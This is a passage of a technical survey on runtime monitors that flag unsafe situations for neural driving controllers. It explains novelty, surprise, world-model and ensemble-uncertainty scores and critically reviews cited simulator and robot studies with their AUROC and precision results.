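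A further experiment compared the novelty score with the errors of a network that labels each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Both networks had been trained on the same 729 daytime images. Images with higher novelty scores generally had larger labelling errors, though with considerable scatter. This links the score to performance on one driving function but does not show that it predicts crashes.

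### Attention maps

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) was built to predict misbehaviour from the controller's attention maps. An attention map is a heatmap that shows which parts of the camera image most influenced the controller's output. On a normal stretch of road, the bright areas might follow the lane edges. *ThirdEye* is based on the idea that an unusual map goes with unexpected driving conditions. One version of its score averages the map over all its pixels. Another uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on maps, as SelfOracle does with camera images.

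ThirdEye was tested in simulation with bad weather and poor light, and also with mutation testing, in which researchers introduce small faults into the controller. These faults are a useful test because a faulty controller can drive badly in ordinary scenery, where a score based only on the image has nothing to detect. ThirdEye predicted 98% of misbehaviours, up to three seconds in advance, and outperformed SelfOracle.

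The 98% means little without a false-alarm rate. Computing heatmaps during the drive also takes enough extra time to make their use in a runtime monitor questionable, according to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024).

### Gradients

A planner also needs forecasts of where other road users will go. These come from a trajectory predictor, a network that predicts a vehicle's likely path from its recent positions. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) developed a novelty score for such networks.

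The obvious score would be the size of the forecasting error, but the true future is not available yet. De Vita and colleagues therefore split the observed past into two halves. They kept the existing encoder fixed and trained a new decoder to predict the second half from the first. The loss L is the negative log likelihood of the positions that the vehicle actually took. Instead of using L as the score, they calculated how steeply it changes with the numbers h that enter the decoder's last layer:

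S = ‖∂L/∂h‖

A large value means that a small change in h would alter the fit a lot. Two scenes with the same loss can have different values. Suppose that in one scene the decoder predicts a position with a standard deviation of 1 metre and is wrong by 1 metre. In another, it predicts with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and is wrong by 0.77 metres. The loss is the same in both because the second forecast's greater precision offsets its larger error relative to its standard deviation. However, the gradient with respect to the predicted position is about three times as large in the second scene.

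De Vita and colleagues tested the score on Shifts, a dataset of recorded traffic. The test data included rain, sleet and snow, and two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. The plain loss had an AUROC of 0.510, barely better than chance, while its gradient reached 0.709. An earlier method that fits a Gaussian mixture to the encoder's features scored 0.568. The choice of layer mattered a lot, since the gradient with respect to the encoder's output reached only 0.602.

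The results on a second dataset, Argoverse, are harder to interpret. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and treated them as novel in the test. They reported AUROCs between 0.703 and 0.792, but the novel paths often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones. They suspect that training had not converged properly with so much of the data removed. An engineer who assumed that high scores mean novelty would in those cases have set the alarm the wrong way round, and could not easily have noticed the mistake without examples of novel driving.

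They also monitored driving policies in Highway, a simplified traffic simulator. They trained a policy by trial and error for each of three tasks and fitted the monitor to 10,000 collision-free drives. They then tested it on 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a crash, taking the score one second before impact.

| Method (AUROC) | Merging | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.958 |
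| Autoencoder on the path | 0.999 | 0.643 | 0.851 |
| Isolation forest | 0.991 | 0.679 | 0.911 |

An isolation forest scores a data point by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest. The monitor took 3 to 4 milliseconds per step. The results are strong and concern actual collisions, but one second is a short lead time, and a car that close to crashing may already be moving in a way that never occurs in safe drives. Half of the test drives ended in a crash, so precision would be far lower on real roads.

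### When the features leave out what is new

Training rewards a steering network only for keeping information that helps it steer. If the network discards the rest, a monitor that measures distance in its features can ignore clouds, but it can also miss a hazard. For example, if the training data never contained a fallen tree, a tree across the lane might produce nearly the same features as a shadow, and no distance measured in those features could then separate the two.

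Kim and colleagues found a clear case of this with handwritten digits. They used several methods to alter images slightly so that the network would misclassify them, then tried to detect the altered images with the likelihood-based score. For one method, the AUROC was 0.995 in the first layer but 0.380 in the last hidden layer. A value below 0.5 means that the altered images tended to look more familiar than the ordinary ones. The distance-based score still reached 0.991 in the last hidden layer, so that layer retained information about the alterations that the likelihood-based score missed.

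Early layers detect only some kinds of novelty well. On photographs of animals and vehicles, the likelihood score detected one kind of alteration almost perfectly in the last layers (0.996) and poorly in the first (0.633). For another kind, an early layer worked best (0.933) and the last layer did poorly (0.593). An engineer would need to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing the layer.

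### When novel images look more likely than familiar ones

Scores based on likelihood have another weakness, even when nothing is missing from the input. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model, which learns a probability density over whole images, on photographs of animals and vehicles. They then gave it photographs of house numbers, which one would expect to be much less likely under the model.

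A generative model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. In bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, the house numbers averaged 2.389 and the new photographs averaged 3.464. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model, including variational autoencoders. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

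For a simplified version of their model, Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the gap to the averages and variances of the two sets of images and to the curvature of the model's density. Such a gap can arise when features follow bell curves. If images have 1,000 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a typical training image lies about √1000, or 32, from the centre, because small deviations in so many features add up. An image with every feature at 0 has the highest density, although no training image is near it.

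The Mahalanobis distance of that image is also 0, so a monitor that raises an alarm only at large distances would not flag it. Dense fog could have a similar effect on a driving network if it weakened all the features and pushed them towards their averages. Whether it does depends on the network, and Nalisnick and colleagues did not test driving images. A second threshold for unusually small distances would catch these images but miss novel images whose distances fall within the normal range.

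## Surprise: when events depart from what a model predicted

A surprise score requires a model that predicts what will happen next from the recent past, and a formula that measures how far events departed from that prediction. The obvious formulas give high scores to some events that nobody would find surprising.

### Surprisal

Surprisal, or Shannon surprise, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened:

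S(x) = −log P(x)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An event with a probability of one half scores 0.7 nats, and a one-in-a-thousand event scores 6.9.

Suppose a model predicts that the car ahead will be 20 metres away in one second. The prediction is a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 1 metre, and the car turns up at 17 metres. For a normal distribution with mean μ, the formula becomes

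S(x) = (x − μ)² / 2σ² + log σ + ½ log 2π

which gives 4.5 + 0 + 0.9, or about 5.4 nats. If σ had been 3 metres, the same observation would have scored 0.5 + 1.1 + 0.9, or about 2.5. A vague model therefore seldom produces a high score, even when the car ahead brakes hard. Lowering the threshold helps little, because the vague model gives 2.0 nats to a car at exactly 20 metres, where it was most expected.

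Distance is continuous, so P(x) here is a probability density, whose value depends on the unit of measurement. In centimetres, all of these scores would be 4.6 nats higher.

Surprisal can also be high when nothing of interest has happened. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dartboard on which every point is equally likely to be hit. Each dart lands on a very improbable point, so its surprisal is high, although nobody learns anything from it. Leaves flickering in the wind could likewise cause high surprisal in a driving monitor that predicts every pixel.

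### Bayesian surprise

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the model's beliefs. If P(x) is the belief before the observation y, and P(x|y) the belief after it, the score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

D = ∫ P(x|y) log [P(x|y) / P(x)] dx

The score is zero if the observation changes nothing, so a dart on the uniform board no longer counts as surprising.

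In traffic, x can be the future position of another car. Suppose the model predicts that the car will be 20 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The car's brake lights come on, and the model changes its prediction for the same moment to 17 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The divergence between the two predictions is 4.8 nats, and the monitor can compute it before the car has come that close.

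Now suppose the new prediction is still 20 metres but has the smaller standard deviation. Events are going exactly as expected, yet the divergence is 0.3 nats because the belief has become more precise. This happens constantly on the road because later predictions use more information than earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues also object that the score becomes "stubborn" as data accumulate. After a million observations, one more hardly shifts the belief, even if it is rare and important. This matters for beliefs about fixed quantities, such as the average braking distance on dry asphalt, but less for beliefs about where a particular car is now, which the model has to form afresh each moment.

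### Residual Information and Antithesis

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, by Waymo researchers Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), presents measures designed to avoid these false signals. It uses a network that predicts the positions of other road users. For each road user, the network outputs several possible routes, with a probability for each route and a normal distribution for the position along it.

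Their first measure, Residual Information, compares the observed outcome with the most likely one:

R(x) = log [max P(x′) / P(x)]

where the maximum runs over all possible outcomes x′. The score is zero whenever the most likely outcome occurs. For the car at 17 metres it is 4.5 nats with the precise prediction and 0.5 with the vague one. The unit of distance cancels out, and every dart on the uniform board scores zero.

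The monitor has the model's full prediction, so it can find that prediction's maximum. Wang and colleagues' objection that finding the maximum requires an omniscient oracle is therefore weak here. A bad prediction still gives a bad score, as with every measure in this family.

The second measure, Antithesis, is a version of Bayesian surprise that counts only outcomes that were previously unexpected and have become more likely:

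A = ∫ over C of P(x|y) log [P(x|y) / P(x)] dx

The region C contains the positions x where log P(x) is below its average under the old prediction and P(x|y) is greater than P(x). For a normal distribution, the first condition means that x is more than one standard deviation from the mean.

In the example, the sharper prediction around 20 metres raises the density only within about 0.7 metres of the mean. No position meets both conditions, so Antithesis is zero. The prediction shifted to 17 metres lies almost entirely inside C and still scores about 4.8 nats.

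Dinparastdjadid and colleagues describe a car on a highway with its turn signal on. The driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to turn the signal off. Bayesian surprise rises when either possibility is ruled out, but the Antithesis measure is designed not to, because both were among the expected outcomes.

They tried the measures on two events that Waymo vehicles recorded. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of the car to its left. In the other, a car stopped abruptly during a right turn and forced the car behind it to react. For surprisal and Residual Information, they compared the observed position with a prediction made one second earlier. For the other two measures, they compared predictions made two seconds apart, both about the position 0.2 seconds ahead.

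Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, as intended. A longer gap between the two predictions produced peaks that were higher and began earlier, because the older prediction had more time to go out of date. Changing how far ahead the predictions extended had no consistent effect.

Two events chosen because they were surprising can't establish a false-alarm rate. The measures also concern surprise at other road users' behaviour, not the controller's. A cut-in may score highly even if the controller brakes in time, and the controller may steer into a parked car while everyone around it behaves predictably. The monitor would also have to filter out irrelevant surprises. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues mention a pedestrian unexpectedly crossing a path in a nearby park, and a neighbouring car changing lanes away from one's own.

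### Predict, observe, compare

A world model extends the same idea to the whole scene. It is a network that predicts the next observation or internal state from the past and the chosen action. At each step, the monitor scores the difference between the world model's prediction and the real observation that follows.

In the concept study *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023) matched detection methods to kinds of anomaly. They assigned reconstruction to unknown objects and changed weather, which are visible in a single frame. They assigned only prediction to anomalies that appear over several frames, such as another driver's strange behaviour. They also warned that large collections of real driving data contain unlabelled anomalies. If the recordings include many drivers running red lights, the model learns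 to expect this behaviour, and the surprise score stays low when a driver runs a red light.

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, built a plain version for robots. They used DreamerV3, a system that trains a world model and a controller together. The world model normally has no further use after training, but they kept it running. At each time t it predicted the next 16 steps, and the score was the average absolute error over them:

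e(t) = (1/16) Σ |x̂(t+i) − x(t+i)|

where x̂ is the predicted observation, x is the real one, and i runs from 1 to 16. The score for a given moment is complete only 16 steps later. The first windows that include a sudden event also average it with ordinary steps, which weakens the signal at the very beginning.

In one simulation, a two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps before gravity increased by 50%. It fell to its knees and kept tripping, and the error rose with each fall. In a real experiment, a 600-gram quadcopter flew around a square while someone hit it with a broomstick. The error peaked clearly and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter regained its balance.

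A third experiment shows how hard it can be to set a threshold. A simulated robot arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. Domberg and Schildbach then tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint to imitate a sudden motor fault. The error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, but it had already reached about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have raised an alarm during the normal pick-up.

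Some of their other changes could not be distinguished from noise in the average error, but often still showed up in individual measurements. They therefore suggest watching single measurements or small groups, though the chosen measurements may not respond to the event that matters. *Self-awareness in intelligent vehicles* (2020) used two small real vehicles to test a monitor that scored pairs of signals. One pair was useless for detecting emergency stops because the steering angle barely changes when a vehicle brakes in a straight line.

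### A threshold without tuning

World models can also give a Bayesian surprise score by comparing beliefs about the internal state before and after the latest image. In 2020, Çatal and colleagues applied this score to automated guided vehicles, which move goods around warehouses and factories. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) went further by also using the model to set the threshold.

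Let z be the internal state, x the current image and h the network's summary of the past. An empty summary, h₀, removes the past. The monitor raises an alarm if

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] > KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)]

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The left side is the Bayesian surprise, the distance between the belief with the image and the belief from the past alone. The right side measures how much closer the image alone comes to the full belief than a blank guess does.

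Suppose, for illustration, that on a familiar frame the full belief is 10 nats from the blank guess and 4 nats from the belief based on the image alone. The threshold is then 6, so a surprise of 1 raises no alarm. On an unfamiliar frame, the belief based on the image alone might be 9 nats from the full belief. The threshold then drops to 1, and if the surprise rises to 5, the monitor raises an alarm. If the threshold is negative, the monitor always raises an alarm, because the surprise is a divergence and can't be below zero.

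Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this on video games and simulated robots by changing the rules or the appearance of the world after training, and recorded 300 episodes in each changed environment. The false-alarm rate in unchanged environments was at most 1%, compared with 17% to 43% on the Atari games for an earlier method that uses several predictors. Even 1% would be high for a car if it applies to single frames, because at 30 frames per second it means a false alarm about every three seconds.

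In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the monitor detected invisible cars and cars of a different colour almost at once, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. It did much worse with a four-legged robot whose damping had changed. The AUROC was close to chance, at 0.512 for lower damping and 0.507 for higher damping, and the average detection delays were 90 and 113 steps. Damping changes how the robot moves but not how the world looks, so each frame may have stayed close to the prediction.

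The result also depends on the type of network used as the world model. With a transformer instead, the AUROC for invisible cars in Freeway fell to 0.771, and the AUROC for cars that stopped moving fell from 0.985 to 0.681.

The monitor is also limited by its training data. In a simple grid game, an agent that always walked from left to right never saw the back of a door, so the monitor later flagged that side as novel, although it had been there all along. Accuracy in this test was 0.49, and it rose to 0.91 when the agent had also trained from the other side. Recordings of competent human driving have similar gaps. The view from halfway onto the verge should therefore give a high score, which is useful, but the view during a harmless three-point turn may give one too.

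### Prediction error and changed dynamics

A monitor can also estimate how the machine itself is behaving and check whether that has changed. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robotic crane. One network estimates hidden properties, such as motor strength, from recent movements and commands. A second network, the world model, uses these properties to predict the next state.

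The monitor computes two scores. The first is the prediction error divided by the world model's predicted standard deviation, so errors count less where the model is uncertain. The second is the change in the estimated properties. The monitor expresses both as Mahalanobis distances from their values in normal runs, and each has its own threshold.

The world model predicts using the properties measured during normal operation, even after they have changed. If it used the current estimate of those properties, it could adapt to a weak motor and correctly predict the crane's sluggish movements, and the prediction error would then not reveal the fault.

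Beddow and colleagues recorded 240 runs of the real crane, with five human operators. Nothing was wrong in 80 runs, something struck the load or its cable in 40, and one motor ran at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed in the other 120. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scores would give an average precision of 0.17.

| Method | Precise motion tracking | Cameras only |
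|---|---|---|
| AWARE (transformer version) | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Best earlier method, also with two scores | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Prediction error alone, recurrent world model | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Prediction error alone, transformer | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Prediction error alone, physics simulator | 0.77 | 0.45 |

Prediction error alone did nearly as well as the full system when measurements were precise. The three methods that relied on prediction error lost 44% of their average precision with camera measurements, which were much noisier. Noise makes every prediction look somewhat wrong, so real faults are harder to pick out. A car's cameras have the same problem in rain or darkness.

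The two scores also caught different faults. Prediction error worked better for collisions and badly weakened motors. The estimated properties mostly revealed milder faults, with motors at 75% or 50%, which were within the networks' training range. With cameras only, the monitor identified the faulty motor in 88% of cases, but its estimates took about 80 steps to settle, or four seconds at 20 steps per second.

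AWARE assumes that the operating conditions stay the same. Beddow and colleagues expect false alarms when a robot moves to new but harmless conditions, such as different terrain. This is a minor restriction for a crane bolted to the floor, but a car goes from dry asphalt to a wet bridge to gravel in one trip. The comparison values would need constant updating, and frequent updates could make a slowly failing brake look normal.

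### Rejecting surprising sensors

Surprise can also decide which sensors the controller should use. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. Their controller, built on DreamerV3, had seven inputs, including a camera, a laser scanner and several bird's-eye views of the road. At each step, the method looked for the combination of inputs whose resulting belief was closest to the world model's prediction:

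choose the subset i that minimises KL[q(z|h, xᵢ) ‖ p(z|h)]

Here q is the belief about the internal state after using the inputs xᵢ, and p is the belief before using them. A missing input would itself cause surprise, so the researchers randomly switched inputs off during training. Seven inputs allow 127 combinations, so the researchers used a faster search that performed about as well as checking them all.

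The closed-loop driving tests covered a stop sign, a right turn and four-lane driving, with up to five corrupted inputs. The corruptions included random noise, glare, unstable brightness and delayed frames. Each result combined 15,000 steps. The ordinary controller's score fell sharply as more inputs were corrupted, often to around zero or below. The version that rejected inputs lost much less, particularly with glare and unstable brightness, although delayed frames still lowered its score.

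At least one input always remained intact, but a snowstorm could corrupt every input on a real car. Four of the seven inputs were bird's-eye views drawn by the simulator, and one of them contained all of the simulator's information about the surroundings. A car has to build such a view from its own sensors, so a dirty lens could spoil several inputs together. The CARLA scores measured reward, so they don't directly show how many collisions the method prevented.

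A more basic difficulty is that a method that minimises surprise may discard the one input that shows a hazard. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and only the camera detects them, the camera becomes the most surprising sensor, and the method may ignore it. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that a system has no way to distinguish the noise in an observation from the part it should act on. Their tests corrupted the sensors but did not include a real hazard that only one sensor detected.

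A second version works with a single input. It uses reconstruction error, computed without past context, instead of Bayesian surprise, and rejects an image if the error is more than five standard deviations above the average. The controller then acts on the world model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives. In the four-lane task, this version scored highest under every kind of corruption tested. Raising the share of corrupted images generally did more harm than making the corruption stronger. The predictions can drift further from the real road the longer the controller relies on them, so the researchers suggest combining the method with a cautious response such as pulling over.

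### Slow drift and expected mistakes

These monitors detect sudden events well, even when each frame looks ordinary, but detect gradual ones poorly. Suppose a car drifts sideways at 0.3 metres per second, or 1 centimetre per frame at 30 frames per second. If the one-frame prediction has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the Residual Information of each frame is only 0.02 nats. After five seconds the car is 1.5 metres off course, but no single frame's score has come near a sensible threshold. Wang and colleagues criticise both surprisal and Bayesian surprise for judging observations one at a time.

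Comparing the car's position with an older prediction helps detect sideways drift. The car drifts 0.6 metres in two seconds, so with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres the score would be 2 nats. But this works only if the older prediction didn't already include the drift. If a good world model's input already contains a few frames of the car moving sideways, the model will predict that the drift continues, and the score will stay low.

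A bad decision by the controller can also produce no surprise, because the world model receives the chosen action as an input. If the controller turns into a bend too late, an accurate world model predicts that the car will run onto the verge. When it does, the observation matches the prediction and the monitor raises no alarm. Detecting this mistake requires comparing the car's action with one appropriate for the scene.

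Domberg and Schildbach assume that a large prediction error coincides with a situation the controller hasn't learned to handle well enough, since the controller and the world model learned from the same data. This is plausible for a quadcopter hit by a broomstick, but the two networks have different tasks and need not fail together. A world model may predict a snowy road accurately while the controller steers badly on it, or make large errors on a shop window full of moving images that the controller rightly ignores.

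The controller and the world model may also both fail to represent the same hazard, such as a fallen tree. The predicted and observed states then agree, and the surprise score stays low as the car approaches the tree. The monitor can help only if the world model represents the hazard correctly when the controller does not.

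## Disagreement and uncertainty in the controller's own output

A world model can forecast events correctly even when the controller steers wrongly. A monitor can test the steering more directly by running several versions of the controller on the same camera frame and comparing their commands. If one version steers left and another steers right, there is little reason to trust either command.

All the versions learn from the same recordings, so they agree closely on familiar roads. Training pushes each network towards the human's steering on the training images, but it sets no target for any other image. For example, the curves y = x and y = x² both pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1) and never differ by more than 0.25 between those points, but at x = 3 they differ by 6. Similarly, two steering networks that start from different random weights can fit the training images equally well but give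 very different commands in a scene very unlike those images.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of N networks with the same design and the same training data. Each network starts from its own random weights and usually receives the images in its own order. For a camera image x, the networks output the steering commands f₁(x) to f_N(x), with mean and variance

μ = (1/N) Σ fₙ(x)

σ² = (1/N) Σ (fₙ(x) − μ)²

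The mean can steer the car, and the variance is the uncertainty score. Here are five outputs, in degrees, for two invented scenes:

| Scene | Five steering commands | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bend | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| The same bend under snow | −3, −3, 1, 6, 9 | 2.0 | 23.2 | 4.8 |

The car would steer 2 degrees in both scenes, so the command alone gives no sign of trouble. But the standard deviation is about 34 times as large under snow.

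### Monte Carlo dropout

Training an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training as a single network. Cheng and colleagues outlined a method that needs less training, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network repeatedly with random units switched off. Engineers normally switch units off only during training, to keep the network from depending too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout also switches them off during the drive and runs the network T times on each image.

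Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, computed the variance of a steering command as

Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − [(1/T) Σ ŷₜ]²

where ŷₜ is the output of pass t. The last two terms are the ensemble's variance formula in another form. The term 1/τ represents noise in the data. It depends on the training settings and not on the image, so it has no effect on which images score highest.

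### Uncertainty before a crash

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal tested two networks modelled on DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator, at around 15 miles per hour. One network output a steering angle. The other chose among 200 steering intervals, each a quarter of a degree wide, and gave a probability for every interval. These probabilities allow another score, mutual information:

I = H(average of the pₜ) − average of the H(pₜ)

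Here pₜ is the list of probabilities from pass t, and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. If one of two passes gives left a probability of 1 and the other gives right a probability of 1, their average is an even split and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If both passes split their probability evenly between left and right, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information rises when the passes produce high-confidence predictions that conflict.

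For the first test, the researchers labelled 200 images by hand, counting an image as unsafe if a straight line at the predicted angle left the road within about three seconds of driving. The variance from the angle network had an AUROC of 0.64, and the mutual information from the interval network had one of 0.77. The scores came from different networks, so the gap may not be due to the formulas alone.

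They then let the car drive until it crashed. Mutual information predicted crashes best three seconds ahead, catching 73% of them with a false-alarm rate of 28%. Without averaging, that rate would produce more than one false alarm a second at the simulator's six frames per second. In the first five crashes, the score first crossed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact, but given the false-alarm rate, some of the earliest crossings may have been unrelated to the crash. The network needed 128 passes per image and kept up with the simulator on a desktop computer, but it would have to run five times as fast to handle DAVE-2's 30 frames per second.

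Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, let the uncertainty slow or stop the car. They give the example of an obstacle in the middle of the road. If half of the sampled networks steer left and half steer right, the mean command aims straight at the obstacle. Their score, decision confidence, is the share of sampled networks whose command is close to the chosen one:

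η = P(|f_w(x) − π(x)| ≤ ε)

Here π(x) is the chosen command, w is a random draw of the network's weights, and ε is the tolerance. In the obstacle example, the mean command would have zero confidence if the tolerance were small, because no sampled network outputs a command close to it.

In the CARLA simulator, the car slowed down and warned its operator when confidence fell below 0.7. Below 0.6, it braked and prompted the operator to take over. It also slowed down if confidence was higher but mutual information exceeded 0.45. The car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle, in conditions absent from its training data. The warnings raised its estimated probability of staying safe from 0.00 to 0.90, each with a margin of 0.05. In familiar conditions, the car remained safe and never stopped to request help.

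This is better evidence than a score computed on recordings, because the alarms changed what the car did. However, the researchers chose the thresholds after watching the uncertainty rise in earlier runs towards the obstacle, so the 0.90 is weak evidence about hazards that were not tried beforehand. Estimating η precisely also takes a lot of computation. By the bound that Michelmore and colleagues used, an error of at most 0.05 with 95% certainty requires 738 samples per decision.

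*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also describes a vehicle that keeps its speed up while the network's predictions are confident and slows down when they are not.

### 265 failures in the Udacity simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on recorded drives by DAVE-2 with 265 failures in total. Some drives took place in extreme weather and darkness, others in milder rain, fog or snow. In a third group, faulty controllers from mutation testing drove in sunny weather.

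The monitor took the highest uncertainty in each time window and compared it with a threshold from a fitted gamma distribution, much as SelfOracle does. The table gives the share of failures caught, followed by the precision, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Method | Extreme conditions | Moderate weather | Faulty controllers | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
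| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% | about 105 times an ensemble's |

The ensembles did best overall, and their largest advantage over SelfOracle was with faulty controllers. Monte Carlo dropout caught nearly as many failures as the ensembles but raised far more false alarms, and extra passes did not help. With 128 passes it took 46.9 milliseconds per image, too slow to keep up with 30 frames per second. Dropout can also harm the driving. Networks that switched off more than 40% of their units could not complete a lap.

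The paper's abstract reports that ensembles detected most misbehaviours without any false alarms, which is true of only some of the results. In extreme conditions, more than half of the five-network ensemble's alarms were false. Warnings also became less reliable with more lead time. In moderate weather, the same ensemble caught every failure one second ahead but only 70% three seconds ahead.

Two features of the method probably overstate how well all five monitors perform. Grewal and colleagues picked the best threshold setting for each monitor from its results on these same drives. They also define false alarms on sunny drives, but elsewhere attribute the low precision to measuring it in abnormal conditions. If the false alarms came only from sunny drives, the precision does not measure how often a monitor would stop a car that was driving well in snow.

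### Choosing the path with the best worst score

An ensemble can also help choose the path. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, developed a method for this called robust imitative planning. Each network k gives a path y the score log qₖ(y|x), the log of the probability density that an expert driver would take that path in scene x. The planner then looks for

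y* = arg max over y of [min over k of log qₖ(y|x)]

In words, it finds each path's lowest score from any network, then chooses the path for which this lowest score is highest. When the car has a destination, an extra term favours paths that end near it. An invented example with three networks shows how the rule differs from averaging:

| Path | Scores from the three networks | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
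| Cut across the inside of the bend | −1, −2, −9 | −4 | −9 |
| Slow down and follow the lane | −5, −6, −4 | −5 | −6 |

Averaging the networks' scores would select the shortcut. The worst-case rule keeps to the lane because one network scores the shortcut as very unlike expert driving. The variance of the scores, 12.7 for the shortcut and 0.7 for the lane, also serves as an alarm signal. In practice, the planner repeatedly adjusts a path to improve its score rather than choosing from a fixed list.

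Filos and colleagues trained their networks on one town in CARLA, then tested them on CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks with features missing from that town, such as hills, roundabouts and turns that were not right angles. The table shows how often the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
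| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Using the ensemble cautiously clearly helped on hills and roundabouts. Whether the planner used the average or the worst score mattered less, and with standard errors of up to 14 percentage points, the results are too noisy to rank the two. Even the best planner failed on more than half of the roundabout drives. On unusual turns, the averaging planner completed more drives than the single network but committed more violations per kilometre (7.9 against 5.6, in the paper's units).

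To test the alarm signal, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to crashes and checked the scores from four seconds before each crash. They found that the variance helped detect the crashes but the single network's likelihood did not. An extended version hands control to an expert when the variance passes a threshold, then learns from the expert's driving. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but such updates can make a network forget what it learned earlier.

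### Comparing a network with itself

A monitor can also look for contradictions within one network, by changing the image in a way that should have a predictable effect on the steering. If the camera image is mirrored left to right, a command of 5 degrees to the right should become 5 degrees to the left. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, built their monitor MarMot on this principle. With s for the steering on the original image and s′ for the steering on the mirrored one, the score is

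u = |−s − s′|

If s is 5 and s′ is −3, the score is 2. Four other versions of the monitor each make one change to the image, either slightly darkening it, slightly blurring it, adding noise, or changing its contrast. None of these changes should alter the steering. (The code for the contrast version actually sets the colour saturation of every pixel to a fixed value.) Each version needs only one extra pass through the network.

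Most of the tests used a small rover with a top speed of about 0.4 metres per second, which followed a track marked with coloured tape. The researchers made it leave the track by applying filters such as fog and noise to its camera images, by covering lines or placing obstacles, or by installing faulty controllers. Each cell gives the share of failures caught on the two test circuits.

| Method | Image filters | Changed surroundings | Faulty controllers |
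|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 35%, 65% | 44%, 56% | 100%, 100% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 31%, 37% | 11%, 11% | 53%, 33% |
| Dropout, 16 passes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 33% |
| SelfOracle, convolutional | 17%, 27% | 18%, 11% | 12%, 9% |

The mirrored image worked best in every column. In normal driving, it raised no false alarms on one circuit and three on the other. It raised many more unnecessary alarms when conditions were abnormal but harmless. On the first circuit, it raised an alarm on 50% of laps with mild filters and 53% of laps with mildly faulty controllers, although the rover stayed on the track every time.

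An alarm counted as correct even if it came long before the failure, and on the first circuit the faulty controllers drove for about 40 seconds on average before leaving the track. The results for faulty controllers held up when Ayerdi and colleagues required the alarm to come four seconds before the failure. For the filters and changed surroundings, performance fell steeply when they required one or two seconds, because the rover often left the track soon after the change.

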